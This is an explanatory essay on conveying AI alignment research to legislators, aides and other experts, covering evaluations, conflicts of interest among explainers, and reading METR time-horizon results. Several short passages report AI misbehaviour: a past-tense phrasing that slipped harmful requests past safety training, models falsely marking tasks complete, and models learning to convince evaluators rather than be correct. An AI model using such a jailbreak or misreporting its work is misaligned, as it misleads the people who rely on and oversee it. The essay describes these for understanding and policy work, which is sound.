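# Explaining technical AI alignment research to policymakers and experts in other fields

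## What alignment research studies and who needs it explained

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Researchers in AI companies, universities, government institutes and non-profit organisations work on it. Governments now write laws and standards for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Many of the people who draft, vote on and apply those rules have no training in alignment research. Somebody has to explain experiments on AI models in a way that a legislator's aide, a lawyer or a biologist can use.

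The science is also unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research for governments, describes the resulting problem for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

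When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can look for the faulty line in the instructions they wrote. A large AI model has no such lines for its behaviour. It consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. The input enters as numbers, which each layer transforms in turn to produce an output.

Developers set a model's weights by training it, not by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model usually learns to predict the next piece of a text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and this repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape the model into a product by training it further on chosen examples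 and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward sometimes comes from people's ratings of the answers and sometimes, in mathematics or programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as content filters, web access and a chat window, to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains several models, including GPT-5.

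A chatbot's politeness, or its refusal to help with a weapon, comes largely from data and feedback, and developers learn what they have produced by testing it. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recommends the phrase "grown, not built" for explaining this to parliamentarians. She is a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI. The phrase describes the weights accurately, but it fits less well with developers' decisions about which data to use, what to reward and when to release a model.

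This kind of training can go wrong in two ways that matter for alignment. First, the reward may only partly capture what the developer wanted. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was in the same place in every training level. Getting the coin and going to that place therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

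The agent still navigated the level competently, but towards the wrong thing. This is why alignment researchers distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do), and why a high score on a test of skill does not show whether a model is aligned. Researchers try to find out which goals training has instilled, correct the wrong ones, and understand a model's inner workings well enough to check its goals. They cannot yet give a numerical guarantee that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour.

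### Evaluation, red-teaming, uplift and open weights

Almost every policy document on alignment uses the term *model evaluation*, which means a test of what a model can do or tends to do under stated conditions. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and might count how many of the known security flaws in a piece of software an AI agent finds. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do. In one that evaluators have used, called "Lazy Checklist", they give a model unrealistic tasks and see whether it falsely marks them as complete.

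Results obtained under stated conditions often fail to carry over to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap". In one example they give, researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models.

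*Red-teaming* is a term from security, where it means simulating an adversary's attack on an organisation. In AI it usually means any deliberate attempt to make a model behave badly. For example, one team of researchers found that putting a harmful request into the past tense could get it past a model's safety training. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, since somebody else may try a phrasing the team didn't think of.

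*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices can plan a laboratory procedure correctly with an internet connection, and 30 out of 100 can with the internet and a chatbot. The uplift is 10 percentage points for that task and similar novices. The same chatbot would probably show a larger uplift if the comparison group had no internet, so an uplift figure means little without the baseline.

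A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Outside researchers can study such a model closely, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term is stricter, and most developers of these models don't release the training data or code.

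### Who reads, and what they ask

Policy staff are the advisers, civil servants and legislative aides who read, summarise and draft for decision-makers. The finding about warm-sounding models shows how much they and the other readers of alignment research differ in what they want from the same result.

A legislator's aide wants to know what the member should say or how the member should vote. The aide perhaps needs to know only that a chatbot can pass the usual tests and still give worse advice after a change of tone, so a bill that relies on test scores alone would miss the problem. The member also has to be able to repeat the point. García Martínez found that parliamentarians care about explaining an issue to constituents and colleagues in their own words, and that they soon forget heavily technical arguments.

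Civil servants in technical bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, need more detail than the aide does. They build tests themselves, so they want to know whether they could run the one being explained, how much it would cost, and whether its result would still hold for the next model.

Alignment research terms are often too loose for lawyers, who need to know what a term obliges someone to do. Bengio and colleagues define alignment by reference to human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. That is reasonable in a glossary, but a statutory duty to keep a model "aligned" would leave open whose intentions count. A model that helps a user commit fraud is aligned with that user. Some terms also already have a different legal meaning. Bengio and colleagues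 use "systemic risks" for risks that arise from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, while the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Copying a sentence from the scientific report into a legal text could therefore change who has which obligations, and to whom.

Scientists from other fields ask how a result was measured. An epidemiologist would want to know who judged the errors, how many models the researchers tried, and what the 10 to 30 points were measured against. Such readers are often the best critics of a claim about AI, because they are familiar with weak baselines and leaky tests. A common fault in AI testing is that the test questions end up in the training data. Familiar words can also mislead these readers. The "biases" in a neural network, for example, are learned numbers and have nothing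 to do with prejudice or skewed samples.

### How little time and staff they have

Legislators' offices have the least capacity to learn about alignment research. Between late 2024 and May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians. She reports that MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, while members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. The staff she met often wanted to learn more about AI but said they lacked the time.

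Those are a campaigner's impressions, and the official staffing figures for MPs are somewhat higher. The budget assumes a "notional" office of five full-time-equivalent staff, according to a written parliamentary answer by Nichols (2026), *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, and many MPs employ more than five. Richard Lloyd, who chairs the authority that sets the budgets, told the Speaker's Committee for the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority that total funding for MPs' staff had risen from £103 million in 2019 to £184 million (*IPSA's Main Estimate and Business Plan 2026-27*, 2026). He said some offices had ten or more people, though offices of that size may rely on part-time contracts. The extra money has not obviously meant more time for policy. The authority's chief executive told the same hearing that casework had grown in volume and complexity since the 2024 election,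 although Lloyd conceded that the evidence on caseloads was still largely anecdotal.

Members of the US House of Representatives have about three times as many staff as MPs. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of 15 per member's office, with 8.4 in Washington and 6.7 in the district. The numbers are approximate because he took them from the House telephone directory. A House member also represents several times as many people as an MP. The law caps each office at 18 permanent employees.

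A legislature can employ specialists on its committees, but the number of U.S. House committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1977 and 2023, from 1,891 to 1,170. Aides also don't stay long in one job. The House's *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019) found that staff in members' offices had held their position for an average of two and a half years. Someone who explains model evaluations to an aide may have to start again with a successor before the relevant bill becomes law.

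None of these sources records how many hours an office spends on AI. But an office with five people, or with eight in Washington who cover everything from farm subsidies to defence, must have little time for any one technical subject.

Official research services exist partly to make up for this. The Congressional Research Service, where Petersen works, answers questions from members and committees of Congress and publishes reports that set out facts and options without recommending a course of action. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress and writes technology assessments. In the UK, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings on research for both Houses, while the House of Commons Library and the House of Lords Library brief members on bills and answer their enquiries. The devolved legislatures also have research services.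 An analyst in one of these bodies may be a more realistic reader for an alignment researcher than a legislator, and the analyst's briefing can serve hundreds of offices.

### Informing, advising and advocating

People who explain research to policymakers may be informing, advising or advocating, and both sides often lose track of which. Informing means stating what is known and how well it is known. Advising also means working out what the evidence implies for a decision the reader has to make. Advocating means presenting the evidence in order to get a particular decision that the advocate wants.

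The staffing figures illustrate the difference between describing, advising and advocating. Petersen counted House staff and recommended nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Feasibility of adjusting statutory limit on number of employees of member office* (2021) gave advice on a specific decision, whether to change the cap of 18, and proposed that Congress raise it to 25 as a short-term solution. An MP who presses the budget authority to fund an extra employee in every office is advocating.

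Bengio and colleagues aim to inform policymakers and state that they make no policy recommendations. García Martínez advocates openly, and her briefings ended with a request that the parliamentarian publicly support ControlAI's campaign. Advocacy can be accurate, and a document without recommendations still reflects choices about what to include. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the 2025 edition had covered. Someone who read only the 2026 edition would get a different idea of which risks to worry about. Problems arise when the writer hides the aim or the reader mistakes it. For example, "Reliable testing before release has become harder" is a finding. An aide may take it as a call for stricter testing, or for giving up on tests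 as a basis for law, but it supports neither without further argument.

### Relevant, credible and fairly produced

Research on what makes expert information usable predates the present concern with AI. The most common starting point is *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003), which concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when the information is salient, credible and legitimate at once. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a later paper on climate projections, defines these terms. Information is salient if it is relevant to its users' decisions, credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, and legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and fair, and took account of the values and interests of the people concerned.

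Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists communicate during volcanic crises. In a companion working paper, Cash, Clark, Alcock and others discussed water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Such case studies can show that successful advice tended to have the three qualities, but not how much each one contributed. AI also changes from month to month, unlike fisheries science. For these reasons, the test is best used as a list of ways advice can fail.

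Separating credibility, relevance and legitimacy helps identify failures that are easy to miss from inside a technical field. Researchers tend to work on credibility and assume that relevance and legitimacy will follow. A careful paper on the coin experiment is credible but irrelevant to an aide preparing for a vote that week. An AI company's evaluation of its own model may be technically sound and highly relevant, since the company knows things about the model that nobody outside does. But its legitimacy is open to doubt, because the company chose the test and profits from a good result.

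Cash, Clark and Alcock also stress that the qualities can trade off against one another, and the *International AI Safety Report* is an example. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to its advisory panel, and reviewers from industry and civil society commented on the draft, which gives governments with opposed interests some reason to accept it as fair. But consultation on that scale takes time. The report was published in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025, so its account of what AI systems could do was already becoming dated when it came out.

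## Who does the explaining and how their interests affect it

People who explain alignment research to governments usually have a stake in what the listener concludes, even when they are honest and well informed. Few people from outside the field balance them. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022) found that experts mostly drove the agenda in the early years of US AI policy, while the public seemed to have little part in shaping concrete solutions. The table lists the main groups of explainers.

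| Who explains | What they know first-hand | Who pays | What they gain if the reader agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | How they trained and tested the model | The company | Trust in the product, and rules the company can live with |
| Government institutes | Results of their own tests, sometimes before a model's release | Taxpayers | A larger role for testing, and continued access to models |
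| University programmes | Their own research | Universities, research funders, donors and sometimes companies | Standing, grants and students |
| Think tanks | Their own analyses, and how policy gets made | Foundations, governments and companies | Influence, which attracts further grants |
| Placed fellows | A technical field, and later the office from inside | Foundations or companies, through a non-profit | A career in policy |
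| Campaign groups | What lawmakers ask and object to | Donors | Support for their measure |
| Investors and industry lobbyists | Business plans and the cost of complying with rules | Companies and investment funds | Cheaper or more favourable rules |

The best-informed people often have the strongest reason to distort what they know. A developer's lobbyist may know better than anyone what a proposed audit would cost, but gains from overstating it. Advocates' figures also need checking. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that the policies it championed would cost the whole industry about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue. The estimate appears in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), an essay the group's director published under the pen name Mass_Driver.

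Universities and think tanks also have interests, though they look more detached. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI runs a boot camp for congressional staff, taught by working researchers with no bill to promote. But academics can have business interests. Fei-Fei Li, a founding co-director of the institute, wrote an op-ed against California's SB 1047 while leading an AI start-up. Think tanks want governments to use their work and like to be able to say so. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

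### Evidence that only developers have

Most evidence about a frontier model starts with the company that made it. Only the developer has the full training data, the records of training and the logs of what users ask. Before release, outsiders can't test the model unless the company lets them.

Companies publish some of what they know in system cards, documents released with a new model that describe how the company tested it. These often include unflattering results, and some of the best-known evidence that models can deceive comes from developers' own tests. But the developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to try to provoke bad behavior, and what to leave out of the card. If a card reports that a model never tried to evade oversight, the reader needs to know how many times testers ran the scenario.

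A reassuring card helps a company justify a release, but an alarming one can also help it, by showing candour and advertising a powerful product, or by building support for rules that large companies can meet more easily than small ones. The AI Now Institute has advocated for AI regulation. In its *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*, co-executive director Amba Kak argues that public fear has made it untenable for AI companies to oppose all regulation, so they try to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Her argument is about motives, which are hard to verify. Mass_Driver doubts that modest safety rules would shut out competitors, since a company that can spend a billion dollars on computing can also afford a million-dollar audit.

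The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) give governments some test results of their own. Both have tested models before release, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. A company could therefore withdraw access from an institute it saw as hostile, which gives the institutes a reason to be tactful in public. Ministers also affect what the institutes explain. When the UK government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

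Testing may also explain why safety researchers gained so much influence in government. An official can do little with a general warning about losing control of AI, but a department can commission, staff and report on a test of whether a model can break into a network. *Best practices already exist*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum (a website for alignment researchers), adds that evaluations, red-teaming and incident reports produce the data that would show whether existing measures are enough.

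This argument is plausible, but it is hard to say how much the tests contributed, because ChatGPT's success, philanthropic money and public warnings from company heads all arrived at about the same time. The emphasis on measurement also favours risks that tests can detect before release over slower ones, such as job losses or the concentration of power. And a measurement does not oblige anyone to act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report red-teaming results, but as Mass_Driver points out, a company could have reported that its model seemed risky and then released it anyway. A reader of the essay replied that having to report bad results is itself a strong incentive to reduce them.

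Experts can better judge a developer's evidence if the company states how often it ran each test, which safeguards were on, who paid any outside testers and which results it withheld. These disclosures cannot show what tests nobody ran would have found. To run and report those tests, outsiders need access to the model, preferably with its safeguards off, and the right to publish without the company's approval. Some proposals go further and would have evaluators work inside the company, but those evaluators are only partly independent if the company selects them and can end the arrangement.

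Employees could also tell governments what a company leaves out, if the law protected them. Many legislators don't know how weak that protection is. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes Mass_Driver's account of meetings in December 2024 at which at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

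### Counting the lobbyists

Some supporters of AI regulation cite a figure of 299 federal lobbyists for four technology companies in 2024. The total comes from an essay by Mass_Driver, who added up 126 lobbyists for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. Mass_Driver used it to argue only that no AI safety bill could get through Congress without the industry noticing, and added that the vast majority of these lobbyists would have jobs even if nobody advocated AI safety, because the companies were fighting over copyright, electricity and privacy. García Martínez later quoted the figure without that caveat as an example of technology companies "ramping up" their lobbying, although a count for a single year can't show an increase.

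Adding company totals may also count some people twice, since lobbyists at outside firms often have several clients. The figure for Meta, at least, matches the one in Issue One's *Big Tech Spent Record Sums on Lobbying Last Year* (2025). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also found "nearly 300" lobbyists for 2024, but that count covers a different set of six companies, including ByteDance and Snap, so it doesn't confirm the 299.

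In the newest count, for April to June 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling from Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reported 307 for the same six companies in the previous quarter. Neither number is comparable with the 299, because Amazon is missing and other companies have joined the list. The figures for single companies are a better guide. Alphabet went from 90 lobbyists in all of 2024 to 111 in one quarter of 2026. Meta had 65 in 2024, 89 in 2025 (from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*) and 86 in the second quarter of 2026.

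Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying that quarter, and Alphabet spent $5.3 million. Anthropic, which began lobbying only in 2024, spent $1.97 million, more than Nvidia ($1.25 million) or OpenAI ($1.2 million).

Those figures cover lobbying on every subject. For AI alone, Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that Meta had 55 lobbyists in 2025, Microsoft had 63 and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91, the most of any organisation. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51, so "lobbying on AI" covers much more than the safety of frontier models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year.

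Estimates of the number of AI lobbyists in 2025 conflict. Sludge reports 6,110, up from 1,672 in 2022, while Energy Daily reports that the consumer group Public Citizen counted just over 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The higher figure may include the same person once for each client. Most of these lobbyists probably work for business. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* reports that corporations and trade groups aligned with them hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

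Investors have their own lobbyists. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised its lobbying budget in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). It later took on a former executive of the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory, who registered as a lobbyist on AI, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Start-ups tell investors directly which rules they worry about, but investors also profit when the companies they own grow faster under lighter rules.

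### The dispute over placed fellows

A placed fellow is a specialist paid by an outside organization to work in a government office, usually for a year or two. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a newer non-profit, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find positions in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. Most of its early fellows came from AI and biotechnology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*.

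In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked for several senators (summarised in Fortune, 2023). These senators included Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, and Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The article raised the concern that a focus on distant risks would draw Congress away from more immediate rules for technology companies.

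Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members give high priority to catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start, and another Moskovitz foundation gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. He also described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers. That is an exaggeration, because their funding comes from a foundation, although Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

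Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work entirely to the host office. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

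The placements show that the fellows had access, but they are much weaker evidence of influence. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill that would give US buyers priority for advanced chips, a cause that many effective altruists would support. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a case for donating to the institute, counts it as a success that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A critic could take the same fact to mean that the funder's influence lasts well beyond the fellowship.

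Technology companies support fellowships as well. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* recounted a December 2023 Politico report that companies including Microsoft and Google were backing the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places scientists in Congress. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) reported that six of the association's AI fellows had started work in the Senate that year. Their hosts included Heinrich and Rounds, who also appeared in the earlier story. Offices with so few staff will probably keep accepting free experts. They could at least make sure the member knows who pays the fellow, and keep the fellow away from bills on which the funder has taken a position.

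Overlapping networks are harder to disclose. RAND has hosted Horizon fellows, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. An aide who hears the same point from a Horizon fellow and a RAND analyst may think two independent experts agree when both learned it from the same group of people.

### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes the issue advocate, who tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices to a preferred one, from the honest broker, who tries to widen the choices or make them clearer. On frontier AI, a broker might set out voluntary testing, compulsory disclosure, licensing, liability and a moratorium, with the drawbacks of each. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which someone pushes for a choice while claiming only to report the science. Critics suspected the fellows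 of roughly this.

Someone who thinks a risk is grave can accurately describe a policy they dislike, but it is harder for them to be an honest broker when choosing which policies to present. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will struggle to present waiting for better evidence as a serious option, and someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will have the same trouble with a moratorium. Adding options is not always neutral either, because an opponent of any rule can keep asking for one more alternative to be studied.

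A useful check is whether supporters of each option would accept the description of it as fair. A worried researcher working alone is unlikely to pass this check, but a group whose members disagree might, as might an institution that bars recommendations, such as the Congressional Research Service. Pielke also thought groups with varied expertise were better placed than individuals to act as brokers.

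García Martínez is an issue advocate. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 UK parliamentarians have now backed her organisation's statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. As members learned more, she and her colleagues moved the conversation towards prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This narrows the choice, but they do it openly. She also advises advocates to give every party the same message, which makes it easier for listeners to compare what they were told.

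Mass_Driver makes a broader case for open advocacy, arguing that research can describe AI developers' bad incentives but only political effort can change them. Yet Mass_Driver estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Mass_Driver also argues that waiting would not avoid opposition, because companies will resist a serious bill whenever it appears, and that experts who believed a disaster was coming but kept quiet would find it hard to explain their silence later.

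The same essay shows how advocacy can exaggerate a finding. It states that researchers have been able to show "mathematically since 2021" that many AI designs are likely to seek power. The best-known proof from that year, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, shows that in certain simplified environments most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open. The proof concerns perfectly optimal behaviour and does not establish what a trained language model will do. An aide who repeated the essay's stronger claim at a hearing could be embarrassed if a mathematician corrected it.

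That danger is one reason to separate explanation from advocacy. Another is that people can judge a finding by the politics of whoever presents it. One reader of the essay argued that safety advocates had worked so closely with the Biden administration that Republicans turned against ideas they had held no strong view on. Mass_Driver replied that Republicans were mostly opposed because they disliked regulation in general and wanted to reject everything Biden had done, and that Republican staffers in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Both were giving their impressions, but if the reader was even partly right, researchers who want members of both parties to trust a test result should publish it separately from any campaign for a bill.

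Refusing to discuss policy options has a drawback too. A parliamentarian once interrupted García Martínez to ask what he or she could do about the problem. An explainer who won't discuss options leaves that question to the next visitor, who may be a lobbyist. A researcher can answer it without hiding a preference by explaining the evidence first, then setting out several options, and only then saying which one they favour and who pays their salary.

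## How a policy brief or technical primer is written

A policy brief is a short document that states a finding and explains what it means for a decision. A technical primer explains how a technology works without arguing for a particular decision. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has published something close to each. *Artificial intelligence: An explainer* (December 2023) is a primer. *Policy implications of artificial intelligence* (January 2024) is closer to a brief because it covers the choices AI raises for government, although the office is impartial and doesn't recommend any of them. Private bodies write primers too. Answer.AI, a research company, wrote one during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier models.

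Scientists who write briefs about their own papers often follow a fixed layout. Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, collected 85 such briefs, and the 65 from Nature-branded journals have a title, a policy problem, the research findings, a description of the study and the policy implications. This layout has no set place for the date of the decision, the conditions under which the finding holds, or the evidence that would overturn it. A brief about AI needs all of these, because models and tests change within months. One workable order for drafting is:

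1. Find out which decision the reader faces, and when.
2. State the finding in one sentence.
3. List the conditions without which that sentence is false.
4. Choose the one number that matters for the decision, and something to compare it with.
5. Explain how the researchers produced the evidence.
6. Explain what would change the conclusion.
7. Set out the options separately from the findings.
8. Ask the original researchers to check the text.

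A primer needs everything on this list except the decision and the options. It also stays useful longer, because an explanation of how developers train a model may be good for years, while a brief is of little use after the vote.

### A result that is easy to get wrong

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for a success rate of 80%. Both measure how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents (models that use tools and act in many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

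In late 2025 METR tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An aide in a hurry might summarize this as "AI can now do five hours of work."

The problem with that sentence is easier to see with a decision in mind. Suppose a ministry must decide by 31 January 2026 whether AI agents may repair its software without anyone checking the repairs. A first attempt at the finding might be: "Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours." This is much better, but it still lacks several conditions that the ministry needs.

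### What "five hours of work" leaves out

The most serious omission in the aide's sentence is the success rate, because few clients would keep a contractor who failed at half of all five-hour jobs. "Half the time" is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

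"Work" is also far too broad, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon for such tasks would be between three and seven minutes. The five-hour figure would therefore be almost useless to an office that fills in web forms all day.

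Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A repair can pass every automatic test and still be so badly written that the ministry's programmers have to redo it.

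The aide's sentence doesn't specify whose five hours these are, either. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, but they are new to the project, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who already knew the ministry's software would probably finish sooner, so a "five-hour" task might replace much less than five hours of that employee's time. Someone also has to write the instructions and check the result.

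Finally, the "five hours" estimate is much less precise than it sounds. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who wrote the note, a lead author on the original time-horizon paper, admits having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Headline writers have the same difficulty. The word "some" in The Decoder's headline signals that the model fails at other tasks of the same length, but "lasting" could suggest that the AI itself works for five hours. A later headline, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), repeats the aide's mistake with a bigger number, although the article explains that the models still fall short of people on work that needs judgment.

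An accurate version for the ministry fits into two sentences:

> In late 2025 the non-profit METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project nearly five hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 hours. It estimated that the model would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take about 27 minutes. Neither estimate covers work outside software or work that a computer cannot check.

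An aide will want to shorten these long sentences. The date and METR's name can move to a footnote. The success rate, the type of task and the fact that the hours are human hours have to stay, because omitting any of them would misstate the finding.

### Choosing the number and its comparison

The ministry should care more about the 27 minutes than the 4 hours 49 minutes, because nobody will catch a bad repair. Even an 80% success rate may be too low. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate above 98%, and that it would need far more tasks than it has to estimate a 99% horizon. The brief should therefore state that the most useful number for the ministry doesn't exist yet.

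A cybersecurity agency might reasonably choose the 50% figure from the same test. If it wants to know whether criminals could use the model to break into networks, a high failure rate is less reassuring, because an attacker can try many targets and needs only a few successes.

Both horizons come from one fitted curve. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, following an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of human time. With *t* for the length of a task, *h* for the 50% horizon and *k* for the steepness, the formula is:

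success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

The curve has only two parameters, so the two published horizons determine it. For Opus 4.5, *h* is 289 minutes, and a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes gives a *k* of about 0.58. The formula then predicts success on about 71% of tasks that take a person one hour and 43% of tasks that take eight. So the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop near five hours.

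This calculation assumes a logistic curve, and METR (2026), in an analysis of its modelling choices, warns that this curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, and the gap between them would shrink from a factor of eleven to about three and a half. A brief that emphasised the gap would therefore rely on the weakest part of the method.

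A number also needs a comparison, and the obvious one for the ministry would be how often human contractors fail. METR's data don't supply this directly, because METR calculates human times from successful attempts only. People also failed or gave up on some tasks, often for reasons unrelated to difficulty. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent re-analysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The ministry would do better to look up its own record of repairs that had to be redone.

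Comparing models with each other is easier, because the errors partly cancel out when the models attempt the same tasks. But small differences still mean very little, and METR's researcher sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Large ratios can mislead too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

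### Where the number came from and what could change it

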